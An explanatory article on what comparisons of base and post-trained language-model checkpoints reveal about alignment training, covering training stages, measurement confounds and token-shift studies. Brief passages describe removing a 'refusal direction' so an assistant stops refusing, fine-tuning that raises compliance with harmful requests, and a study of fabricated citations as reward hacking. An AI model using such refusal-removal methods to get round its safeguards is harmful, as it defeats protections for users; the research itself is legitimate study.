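# What paired base and post-trained checkpoints show about alignment training

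## What are base and post-trained checkpoints, and why compare them?

A large language model goes through two phases of training before most people use it. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict text by training on trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code. The result is a base model. During post-training, the developer trains the same network further until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, publish a checkpoint from the end of each phase, and a few also publish checkpoints from the stages in between.

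Comparing such paired checkpoints is the most direct way to find out what post-training did. This matters for AI alignment because developers do much of their work on a model's behavior during post-training. From the post-trained model alone, researchers cannot tell whether training removed a dangerous ability or only made it less likely to appear. However, released pairs rarely isolate the effect of alignment training, because the stages that teach a model to refuse requests usually also teach it to solve equations and call software tools. Most of the evidence therefore concerns post-training as a whole.

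### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might assign 0.8 to "Canberra" and 0.1 to "Sydney", with the remaining 0.1 split among all the other tokens. A program generates text by drawing one token according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and running the model again.

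Pretraining adjusts the weights to make the actual next token in the training text more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, so the penalty is 0.22 when p is 0.8 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. This rewards truth or helpfulness only where the training text happens to be true or helpful. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data, code and checkpoints of every stage. The base model trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then, in midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on another 50 or 100 billion that prepare it for long documents.

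Given the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?", a base model continues whatever document the line probably came from. It may continue a forum post ("I spilled it on Saturday and the landlord comes on Thursday"), add more questions to a list of household tips, or answer the question. A post-trained assistant treats the line as a request and advises blotting the stain, dabbing it with cold water and not rubbing. The base model may encode all the same facts about wine and wool, but the two models differ visibly in which continuations they make probable.

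Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with example responses. SFT uses the same −ln p penalty as before, normally counted only over the response tokens, but applies it to different text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the SFT set for "Think", the reasoning version of Olmo 3, contains about 2.3 million worked solutions, all generated by two other language models.

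The next stage trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, using the model from the start of this stage as a reference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an older, less direct method used at the same stage. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer. They then have the language model generate its own responses and adjust its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely.

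Many recent recipes end with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes answers that a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests, and training makes answers like those that passed more likely. Karouzos and colleagues count about 200,000 pairs in the Think line's preference stage and about 105,000 prompts in its RLVR stage.

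Not all developers follow this order. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss public-sector model trained with SFT, then RLVR, then DPO. The smaller of its two sizes goes through one further stage, which trains it towards a published charter of values. A checkpoint taken "after reinforcement learning" is therefore intermediate in one family and final in another. Olmo 3 also has a set of "RL-Zero" models, for which RLVR starts directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

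Post-training takes much less time than pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days to train and its post-training took about nine, mostly on 1,024 GPUs. The nine days include repeated runs to find good settings.

### Activations and the chat template

The model passes the prompt through several dozen layers to produce next-token probabilities. In each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token position, and these vectors are its activations. The vector at one position can draw on those at earlier positions but not later ones, and the next-token probabilities come from the last position after the final layer (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). A 32-layer model reading a 100-token prompt thus produces 3,200 vectors. A researcher can record all of them in both checkpoints, compare them, or copy one from the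 base model into the post-trained model and see how the answer changes.

Before a user's question reaches the assistant, software wraps it in the chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn starts and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The template's closing tokens sit between the question and the reply, and the model produces the first word of the reply from the activations at the last of these tokens. If the effects of post-training are concentrated at particular positions, these few tokens are a natural place to look.

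Some developers include assistant-like material in a base model's training. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, trained the template's control tokens in its Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base model so that people who adapt the model later can skip that step. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into Olmo 3's midtraining. In practice, a "base" model is one that its developer has not yet turned into an assistant, though it may have been trained on assistant-like text.

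### A distance between two sets of probabilities

Much of the evidence on paired checkpoints comes down to asking how far apart two probability distributions lie. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over every token x. It is zero when the two agree everywhere and grows as P puts weight on tokens that Q considers unlikely. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat.

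Suppose only two tokens are possible, "Yes" and "No". The base model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the post-trained model assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the post-trained model from the base model is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), which is 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23 nats. Swapping the models gives about 0.31, so researchers have to state which direction they used. Both models rank "Yes" first, so a researcher who only counted changed first choices would find no change, although the post-trained model assigns "No" a quarter of the probability that the base model does.

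KL divergence also appears inside the training itself. In RLHF, developers commonly maximize

reward − β · KL(model in training ‖ model at the start of the stage),

with β setting how dearly the model pays for drifting away from where it began. DPO starts from the same trade-off and solves it without a separate reward model. The pull back towards the starting point is one reason to expect the two ends of a pair to resemble each other, but it is a choice and not a law: the RLVR stage of Olmo 3 has no such penalty, Karouzos and colleagues note.

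### What a pair holds fixed

Two models from different companies differ in architecture, pretraining data, random initial weights and many smaller design choices. If one invents more references than the other, any of these differences could be the cause. A base model and its post-trained version share the same architecture and pretraining data, and post-training starts from the base model's final weights, so any difference between the two comes from post-training.

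*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests whether post-training makes models fabricate more. This requires a base model for comparison, which is unavailable for closed models. Among closed models, the effect of post-training can't be separated from other differences between the models. The study therefore runs its main tests on three open series, each with four checkpoints from base to final model.

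Shared starting weights also keep the internal vectors of the two checkpoints largely comparable, number by number. Laubrock could therefore connect the lower layers of one checkpoint directly to the upper layers of the other, without a translation step, and still have a working model.

Model diffing is the search for what training changed inside a model. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Just as programmers review the lines of code that changed since the last version, safety auditors might review what changed since a model they had already examined. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an early public account of the team's thinking, describes the aim as comparing models systematically at the level of concepts and abstractions.

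Comparing a base checkpoint with its post-trained version is appealing because nobody can yet fully explain what a language model computes. If fine-tuning makes only a few changes and leaves most of the model's structure unchanged, as Lindsey and colleagues hoped based on earlier results, then explaining the changes is much easier than explaining the whole model. Their tool for this, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary of internal features for both checkpoints.

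### Which pairs exist

Most public families offer two ends and nothing between. Three offer a checkpoint for each main stage.

| Family | Developer | Public checkpoints | Largest size with a public base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Meta | base, final | 405 billion parameters |
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | base, final | 72 billion |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | base, final | 30 billion |
| Gemma 2 and 3 | Google | base, final | 27 billion |
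| OLMo 2 | Allen Institute for AI | base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | 32 billion |
| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | base; SFT, DPO and RLVR for both Think and Instruct; RL-Zero at 7 billion | 32 billion |
| Apertus 1.5 | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS | base, SFT, RLVR, DPO; charter stage at 8 billion only | 70 billion |

Outsiders have filled some of the gaps. Tülu 3, also from the Allen Institute, is a separate post-training of Meta's Llama 3.1 with public stages, and Zephyr is a similar project for Mistral 7B. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses both, along with the OLMo models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) also saves checkpoints within each stage, every 200 to 1,000 updates. It runs a controlled version of the OLMo 2 recipe at 1 billion parameters and starts each stage from the final weights of the previous one.

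Comparing only the base and final checkpoints shows the combined effect of everything the developer did between them. With a checkpoint from each stage, a researcher can trace a change to a particular stage, provided they check which checkpoint each one was trained from. Karouzos and colleagues point out that SFT for Olmo 3's Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, not directly from the base model as one might assume. The difference between the base and Instruct-SFT checkpoints therefore also includes the effect of training on 2.3 million reasoning traces.

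Public base versions are scarcer among the largest models. Closed models have none, so only their makers can run the comparison, as Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet. As of late 2026, only some of the largest open-weight releases include a base version. Moonshot AI released *Kimi K2 Base*, but the model card for its successor, *Kimi K3*, lists no base version, and K3's thinking mode is always on. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and came out in late July, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). Qwen names no base for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, released in August, either. That is weak evidence, since the same page leaves out Qwen3.5 base models that do exist, but it fits the finding in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) that the latest Qwen generations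 have no base models in the larger sizes.

DeepSeek is the clear exception. Its V4 series, which NVIDIA (2026) dates to April, includes public base versions at 292 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. However, the larger one is hard to study because its weights alone take up 1.6 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, and few university groups have that much available. Most published comparisons use models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, so applying their results to the strongest assistants is mostly extrapolation.

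### Three candidate answers

Post-training might add abilities, so that the assistant can do things its base model could not do under any prompt or in any reasonable number of attempts. The Chinese developer Z.ai built *GLM-5.3* on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits post-training with every gain, including a 50% improvement on its in-house coding benchmark and more than double the score on benchmarks of exploiting software flaws. But these results compare two post-trained models, so they don't show how much of the skill a patient user could have gotten from the shared base model.

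Post-training might suppress behaviours that the base model shows. In that case, the machinery for them is still in the assistant's weights, and an unusual prompt or a little further training can bring them back. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning masked abilities in a way that was easy to reverse. This is the most worrying answer for safety, because a model that refuses to help with a weapon would then need only a short training run to start helping.

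Or post-training might mainly change when and how a model uses abilities it already has. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Every Olmo 3 checkpoint they tried, including the base model, got at least one answer right on 94 to 97% of the questions. On a single attempt, the base model scored 56% and Think scored 93%. They interpret this to mean that the base model already had the ability but used it less reliably. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a well-known, stronger version of this view. It holds that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and mainly picks up format and style afterwards.

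The border between the first answer and the third depends on how many attempts the base model gets. A base model gives almost every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write anything, but a skill that appears once in a million samples is absent for practical purposes. GSM8K is also easy by current standards, and harder problems or more than sixteen attempts could give a different result. Different answers can also hold for different skills in the same model. In Laubrock's six base models, post-training on average made the answers worse at telling AI-written German texts from human ones, but in several of the same models it repaired answers about whether a negated sentence is true.

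## What makes a comparison between the two checkpoints fair?

A comparison between two checkpoints can be unfair even if they share an architecture, pretraining data and starting weights, because the researcher also chooses what text to give each model, how to get answers from it and how to score them. These choices usually differ between the two models. For example, the post-trained model gets its chat template and the base model gets plain text, so a difference in the results could come from the training or the format.

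### What the chat template adds to a difference

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) measures how much the format contributes. The study runs 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions through the base and assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, both as raw text and inside the assistant's chat template. It records the activations at the last token of every prompt. Subtracting one activation vector from another gives a difference for each prompt, and the 200 differences side by side form a matrix.

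Researchers usually want to know how many separate directions such a change involves and which direction dominates. Nakamura counts directions with the effective rank. Each singular value σ of the matrix measures how much of the difference lies along one direction, and the effective rank is the smallest k for which

σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ 0.95 · (the sum of all the σ²).

An effective rank of 12 therefore means that 12 directions account for 95% of the squared size of the change.

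Nakamura checks the dominant direction by comparing it with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. The refusal direction is the assistant's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones, and removing it from the activations stops the assistant from refusing. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

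There are four ways to do the subtraction. The figures are averages over layers, in the order Llama, Gemma, Qwen.

| Difference | Calculation | Effective rank | Cosine with refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | assistant with template − base with raw text | 46, 34, 34 | 0.32, 0.37, 0.18 |
| Template-controlled | assistant with template − base with template | 12, 17, 16 | 0.34, 0.39, 0.18 |
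| Within-assistant | assistant with template − assistant with raw text | 54, 60, 40 | – |
| Difference-in-differences | template-controlled difference on each harmful request − its average on harmless questions | 41, 43, 59 | 0.77, 0.86, 0.50 |

Giving both models the template cuts the effective rank of the difference by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen, so the naive subtraction makes the effect of post-training look more spread out than it is. The within-assistant difference isolates the effect of formatting, since the weights don't change, and it involves more directions than the naive difference in all three models. A likely reason is that the last token of a raw prompt varies with the question, while the template always ends in the same token. The naive subtraction also compares activations at these two different kinds of token.

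Matching the template barely affects the dominant direction, though. Harmful and harmless prompts share a large shift, which hides any change specific to harmful ones. The difference-in-differences removes this shared shift. Suppose one number in the activation vector rises by 7 between the base model and the assistant on harmful requests, and by 5 on harmless questions. Training and leftover formatting raise it by 5 on any prompt, so only 7 − 5 = 2 is specific to harmful requests. This assumes the general effect is equally large for both sets, so the harmless prompts should resemble the harmful ones in length and form.

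With the difference-in-differences, the cosine with the refusal direction rises from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86. Some of that rise follows from the algebra. Averaged over prompts, the difference-in-differences equals the refusal direction minus the same harmful-versus-harmless contrast in the base model, so the two will look alike whenever the base model's contrast is small. The result confirms that the common shift was hiding the refusal direction, but it isn't an independent discovery of that direction. A single shift common to all the prompts also made the template-controlled change look compact. When Nakamura subtracts the average difference first, the template-controlled ranks rise from 12–17 to 76–80.

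### Which text should both models read?

Giving a base model the chat template causes its own problems. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) found that many models contain special tokens that never appeared in training, so those models have learned nothing about them. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish. Some of the common shift in Nakamura's data may occur because the tokens are unfamiliar to the base models.

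One compromise is to label the turns in ordinary words. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* gave both versions of Gemma 2 2B conversations labelled "User:" and "Assistant:", because the official template "often breaks the base model". *LLM DNA* (2025), which tries to tell from models' outputs whether one descends from another, also drops the template for assistants, and its accuracy improved by 1 to 3%. The drawback is that an assistant without its template is not quite the system people use.

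Since no format is neutral, the most informative design runs both models with and without the chat template. *As a Language Model* (2026) does this to study how models refer to themselves. If a behavior appears when the template is added and the weights stay the same, the format triggers it. Where the full design is impossible, an extra condition can remove part of the confound. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) had to reword its prompts for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, so it also ran the assistant version on the reworded prompts inside the chat template. Any difference that remains between the two models can't come from the wording, but it could still come from the template.

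The content of the prompts also matters. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the base and assistant versions of Gemma-2-9B. Their activations had a similar structure at every depth on web text, but diverged in the later layers on prompts that test instruction-following. A study that used only web text could conclude that post-training had barely changed the model.

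### Getting a base model to show what it can do

A base model that continues a question with more questions may still be able to produce the answer, so its score depends heavily on the prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% given only the question, 26.5% with Qwen's chat template, 23.8% after four worked examples, and 0.0% with the template that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. If a post-trained version scored 40%, post-training would appear to have added anywhere from 1.8 to 40 percentage points, depending on which of these figures served as the baseline.

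The best prompt also differs between model families. Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with the R1 template than without one, whereas Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template. Liu and colleagues therefore chose each model's template by how often it led to an answer. That seems fairer than using one prompt for all models, as long as the search for a good prompt is equally thorough for each.

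Worked examples are the most common remedy, but they don't always help. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each GSM8K question. Eight examples raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model's score from 57% to 74% but lowered the Qwen3-8B base model's from 98% to 93%. Assistants can need examples too. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant solved about 58% of questions without examples and 91.5% with them, while its base model rose from 91% to 95%.

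Munjal and colleagues emphasize that base models beat assistants by up to 33 points when given no examples. This is weak evidence that post-training harmed reasoning, because the two kinds of model were sampled differently. For the base models, the researchers started each attempt from a different first token and then always chose the most likely next token. For the assistants, they used ordinary random sampling. They leave a test with identical sampling to future work. The choice of grader also affected the size of the gap. On another mathematics benchmark, the base version of Qwen3-14B led its assistant by 10.8 points under one grader and 0.8 under another.

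*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) has better controls. It prompts models for random outcomes, such as coin flips, and measures the distance between the distribution of their answers and the target, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The base model gets three worked examples, and the assistant gets its chat template. To check that the base model can follow the task, the study also prompts for lists of 20 outcomes, and the base model's lists stay within 0.20 of the target on all five tasks. Another test keeps the prompt fixed and adds the weight change between Qwen2.5's base model and its assistant in increasing amounts. The distance for single answers grows at every step, from 0.20 to 0.52, and format can't explain that trend because the prompt is the same throughout.

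Sampling temperature sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities before the program draws a token. At temperature T, each probability p becomes p^(1/T), rescaled so that the total is 1. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 stay the same at T = 1 but become 0.91 and 0.09 at T = 0.6. If each checkpoint runs at its own recommended temperature, the post-trained checkpoint may look less varied for that reason alone. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 for every Olmo 3 model, although the developer recommends 1.0 for the base. The matched settings made the base model's answers 11% less varied in meaning, which is small compared with the losses they found after post-training.

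The scoring method must also suit both kinds of output. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), the Olmo 3 7B base model wrote 433 tokens on average, while the assistant wrote 31. Rules for detecting refusals were uninformative for the base model's output, so the researchers relied on a language model to judge both models' outputs.

### Base models that have already read assistant data

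A fair prompt doesn't make the comparison fair if the base model has already been trained on the kind of data whose effect the researcher wants to measure. Olmo 3 is the best-documented case. Ettinger and colleagues count 6.1 billion tokens of instruction data and about 8.3 billion of reasoning traces in the base model's midtraining mix, together over 14% of the total. Some of the instruction data comes from the SFT set of Tülu 3, and some of the traces come from QwQ, a reasoning model that also wrote part of the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think.

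This data improves the base model. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining with and without it, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Adding it raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

Olmo 3's base model was trained on many assistant-style exchanges, but without the chat template's special tokens. In a trial that included these tokens, the model kept printing them in its answers. The program that extracts answers then failed, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to 0. Writing the tokens as ordinary text gave 46.0%. Comparisons that use this base model are therefore affected both by its exposure to assistant-style exchanges and by its unfamiliarity with the template.

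Midtraining data can also include the benchmark questions later used to test the model. Ettinger and colleagues found complete validation or test sets of some benchmarks in their sources, particularly in Flan, a collection of instruction data. They removed the matches they detected. The leakage had raised some scores, including those on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, but not the GSM8K score.

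Other base models besides Olmo 3 were trained on such data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan in the midtraining pool of Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) attributes the Qwen2.5 base models' ability to follow instructions to heavy use of synthetic data in pretraining. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen2.5 math models were trained on questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why they do best with no template. Developers who don't add such data on purpose may still collect chatbot output from the web. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) can't rule this out for Llama or Mistral, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model.

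Assistant data in midtraining makes comparisons more likely to find a trait in both checkpoints. Such a trait may have come from that data or from ordinary human text, and the pair can't show which. If a trait appears only in the post-trained checkpoint, and the researchers gave the base model a fair chance to show it, the case that post-training produced it is stronger because the base model had already trained on assistant data.

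### What a released pair can say about causes

Even a perfectly matched pair can't separate the effects of the different parts of post-training. Checkpoints from each stage show when a trait changed but not why, because each stage changes both the data and the method. Karouzos and colleagues, for example, conclude that the composition of the training data determines the loss of variety. Their comparison of released checkpoints supports only their weaker claim elsewhere that the stage at which variety falls "co-varies" with the data.

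*Value Drifts* (2025) shows how a stage-by-stage comparison can understate how much preference training can change a model's values. It tracked the stances that models take on value-laden questions. SFT moved them toward the stances in its training data, and preference training on widely used datasets then changed little, because the better and worse responses in those datasets differed too little in values. When the researchers built preference data with a much wider gap, preference training overrode what SFT had taught.

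To settle such a question, researchers need a training run in which they change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) extended this control to pretraining in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic problems, with separate data for each stage. The same calculation could appear in a story about a zoo or a school. In one experiment, they kept the reinforcement learning fixed and varied how often simple problems in a rare story setting appeared in pretraining. When these problems made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting. When they made up 1%, the skills did carry over, even to problems ten times as long as the pretraining examples from that setting.

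A released pair contains only one pretraining run, so it can show whether training succeeded or failed, but not why. A smaller experiment can test a suspected cause, but a small model trained only on arithmetic may not behave like a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the web. For large models, the best available evidence is often a public pair combined with such an experiment.

### A checklist for the studies that follow

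- **Format:** Did both checkpoints read the same tokens? If not, did the researchers measure what the format does by itself?
- **Elicitation:** Before concluding that the base model lacks an ability, did they try examples and several prompts?
- **Sampling and scoring:** Did both models get the same temperature, number of attempts and decoding method, and does the grader work on a base model's rambling answers?
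- **Earlier data:** Could the base model have picked up the trait from instruction data, reasoning traces or leaked test questions?
- **Cause:** If the study credits a particular stage or dataset, did anyone retrain a model with only that changed?

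## How much does post-training change the choice of each token?

One simple way to measure the effect of post-training is to count how many token choices it changes in an assistant's replies. The count was low for the chat models of 2023. In one assistant's replies, over 90% of the tokens were among its base model's three most probable. This became important evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But a few changed tokens can greatly change the rest of a reply, and researchers still disagree about how much to conclude from the count.

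### The hypothesis and its 1,000 examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, alignment only makes the model pick the kind of document in which a helpful assistant answers, and a small set of examples should be enough.

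"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and responses, without any preference training. The researchers took 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with April 2023 versions of other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

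LIMA is now mainly of historical interest. The models it was compared with are long out of date, and the SFT set for Olmo 3 Think is about 2,300 times as large as LIMA's. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) also showed a weakness in LIMA's evaluation. The paper fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the math copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging prompt to compare their answers, chose the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the math copy 0.24% of the time. Preference ratings can favor a well-presented wrong answer, so they are a poor test of whether post-training teaches anything besides presentation.

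### Ranking the assistant's tokens with the base model

LIMA showed how little data it takes to make a passable assistant, but not what the data changed. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked at the token choices directly. Their method has three steps:

1. The assistant answers a question, choosing its most probable token every time.
2. At each position, the base model reads the question and the assistant's answer so far, and assigns probabilities to the next token.
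3. The researchers look up where the assistant's token stands in the base model's ranking. Rank 1 makes the position "unshifted", rank 2 or 3 "marginal", and any lower rank "shifted".

Suppose a user asks which planet has the shortest year, and the assistant replies "Great question! Mercury has the shortest year: 88 days." With invented ranks, the analysis might look like this:

| Assistant's token | Rank in the base model | Class |
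|---|---|---|
| Great | 60 | shifted |
| question | 1 | unshifted |
| ! | 1 | unshifted |
| Mercury | 2 (after "The") | marginal |
| has, the, shortest, year | 1 each | unshifted |
| : | 3 (after a comma and a full stop) | marginal |
| 88 | 1 | unshifted |
| days | 1 | unshifted |
| . | 1 | unshifted |

Nine of the twelve tokens are unshifted, two are marginal and one is shifted. The shifted token is a pleasantry, while the base model ranks both facts, "Mercury" and "88", at or near the top.

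The proportions were similar in real replies. Over 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens from Llama 2 7B's chat version were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, leaving 7.8% shifted. Lin and colleagues also tested Vicuna, which other developers made from the same base model with SFT alone, and the SFT version of Mistral 7B. They report that 5–7% of tokens were shifted in all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% implied by their Llama 2 figures.

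Most of the shifted tokens open a reply politely ("Thank", "Hello"), organize it ("Here", "However", the "1" that starts a list), or belong to refusals and warnings ("sorry", "cannot", "Remember"). Names, weights and other facts mostly appeared at unshifted positions. Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in the replies comes mainly from the base model.

### Why the first words differ most

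The shifts are most common at the start of a reply. In Lin and colleagues' data, the KL divergence between the two models falls as the reply goes on, and by the end the base model gives the assistant's tokens probabilities close to 1. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. They ran the base model's middle-layer activations through the remaining layers of the chat model and compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's own. Over 512 conversations, the KL divergence was more than three times as large on tokens 2 to 10 of the reply as on the whole reply. They left out the first token, so the full contrast may be larger.

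One reason is that the first few words determine what kind of reply follows. "Sorry" leads to a refusal, "Here are" leads to a list, and a second question leads to a page of unanswered questions. If post-training mainly changes which kind of document the model writes, it should change token choices most in those first few words.

The other reason is the method, because some of the agreement in later tokens comes from the assistant's own prefix. By token 50, the base model has read 49 tokens of the assistant's answer, which help it predict the next one. Its rank for "88" shows how it would continue "Great question! Mercury has the shortest year:", but it might never have started such a sentence on its own.

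Small differences also compound. A 200-token reply with 7% shifted positions contains 14 shifted tokens. A token of rank 4 or lower has a probability of at most 1/4, because at least three others are as probable. The base model's chance of choosing all 14 is therefore at most (1/4)¹⁴, or about one in 270 million, even if it matches the assistant everywhere else. Two models can therefore match on 93% of tokens and still almost never write the same reply, though the base model may still be able to write an equally good answer in other words.

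Ranks also don't reflect changes in the probability of a model's top token, as in the earlier "Yes" and "No" example. A token can count as unshifted with a base probability of only 0.3, even though the base model, when sampling, would produce a different token 70% of the time.

### Can a few words turn a base model into an assistant?

If a base model only lacks the right opening and connecting words, supplying those words should make it behave like an assistant. Lin and colleagues tested this with a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens, which contained general instructions and three example answers in an assistant's style. OpenAI models graded the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with the prompt, slightly above Meta's chat version at 4.67. At 7 billion parameters, the prompted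 base model scored 4.33, below the chat version's 4.47.

*NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) inserts words from a much smaller assistant model while the base model generates text. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token drops below a threshold, 0.3 or 0.4 depending on the model family. The assistant then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The method relies on uncertainty because base models tend to be unsure where post-training changed the choice of token. In one test with Llama 2 70B, a threshold of 0.5 caught over 80% of the positions where the choice changed while flagging only 11% of all positions.

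In most tests, about 10% of the final text came from the small assistant. The table gives average percentage scores on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. The second column of scores is for a three-example prompt like that of Lin and colleagues.

| Family (large model, small model) | Large base | Large base with example prompt | Small assistant | Large base with nudging | Large assistant |
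|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 16.2 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The scores in the first column probably understate what the base models can do, because they received bare instructions and no examples. Some of the gain could also come from the small assistant's own skill, but that can't explain every result. On a benchmark that requires joining the last letters of several words, the Gemma 2 base model got 6.7% right and the small assistant 4.7%, but together they reached 86%, more than the large assistant's 82%. Using a larger base model also improved the combined scores a lot, while using a larger nudging model barely helped. This supports the view that most of the ability came from pretraining.

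In mathematics, results differed by model family. On GSM8K, the nudged OLMo model scored 24.2%, well above the large assistant's 14.1%. The nudged Llama 2 model scored 46.2%, close to its large assistant's 48.5%, while the nudged Gemma 2 model scored 74.6%, further below its large assistant's 85.4%. Fei and colleagues leave open how well the method works for instructions with several sub-tasks, for hallucination and for human values. They also note that newer post-training often targets mathematics and coding specifically, and that a few connecting words may not replace such training.

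### Separating style from the rest

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation vector by a matrix to produce a score for every token. They froze the rest of the base model and trained an adjustment to this matrix to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the assistant's. The adjustment can make "To" more likely than "##" at the start of an answer, but it can't change how the earlier layers combine information from different parts of the text.

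For Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustment recovered all of the chat version's gains on tests of toxic and harmful output. It cut the smaller base model's compliance with harmful requests from 66% to zero. It recovered 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but only 58% on GSM8K. Style alone didn't make the model safe, since fine-tuning the smaller base model on LIMA's examples raised its compliance with harmful requests from 66% to 84%.

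In one GSM8K problem from the study, the adjustment reproduced the assistant's step-by-step presentation but not its correct addition. A customer spends $204, $160 and $330 at a bakery, and the model has to find the total. The unmodified base model added up the wrong numbers. With the adjustment, it worked step by step and got all three amounts right, as the assistant did, but gave their sum as $894 instead of $694.

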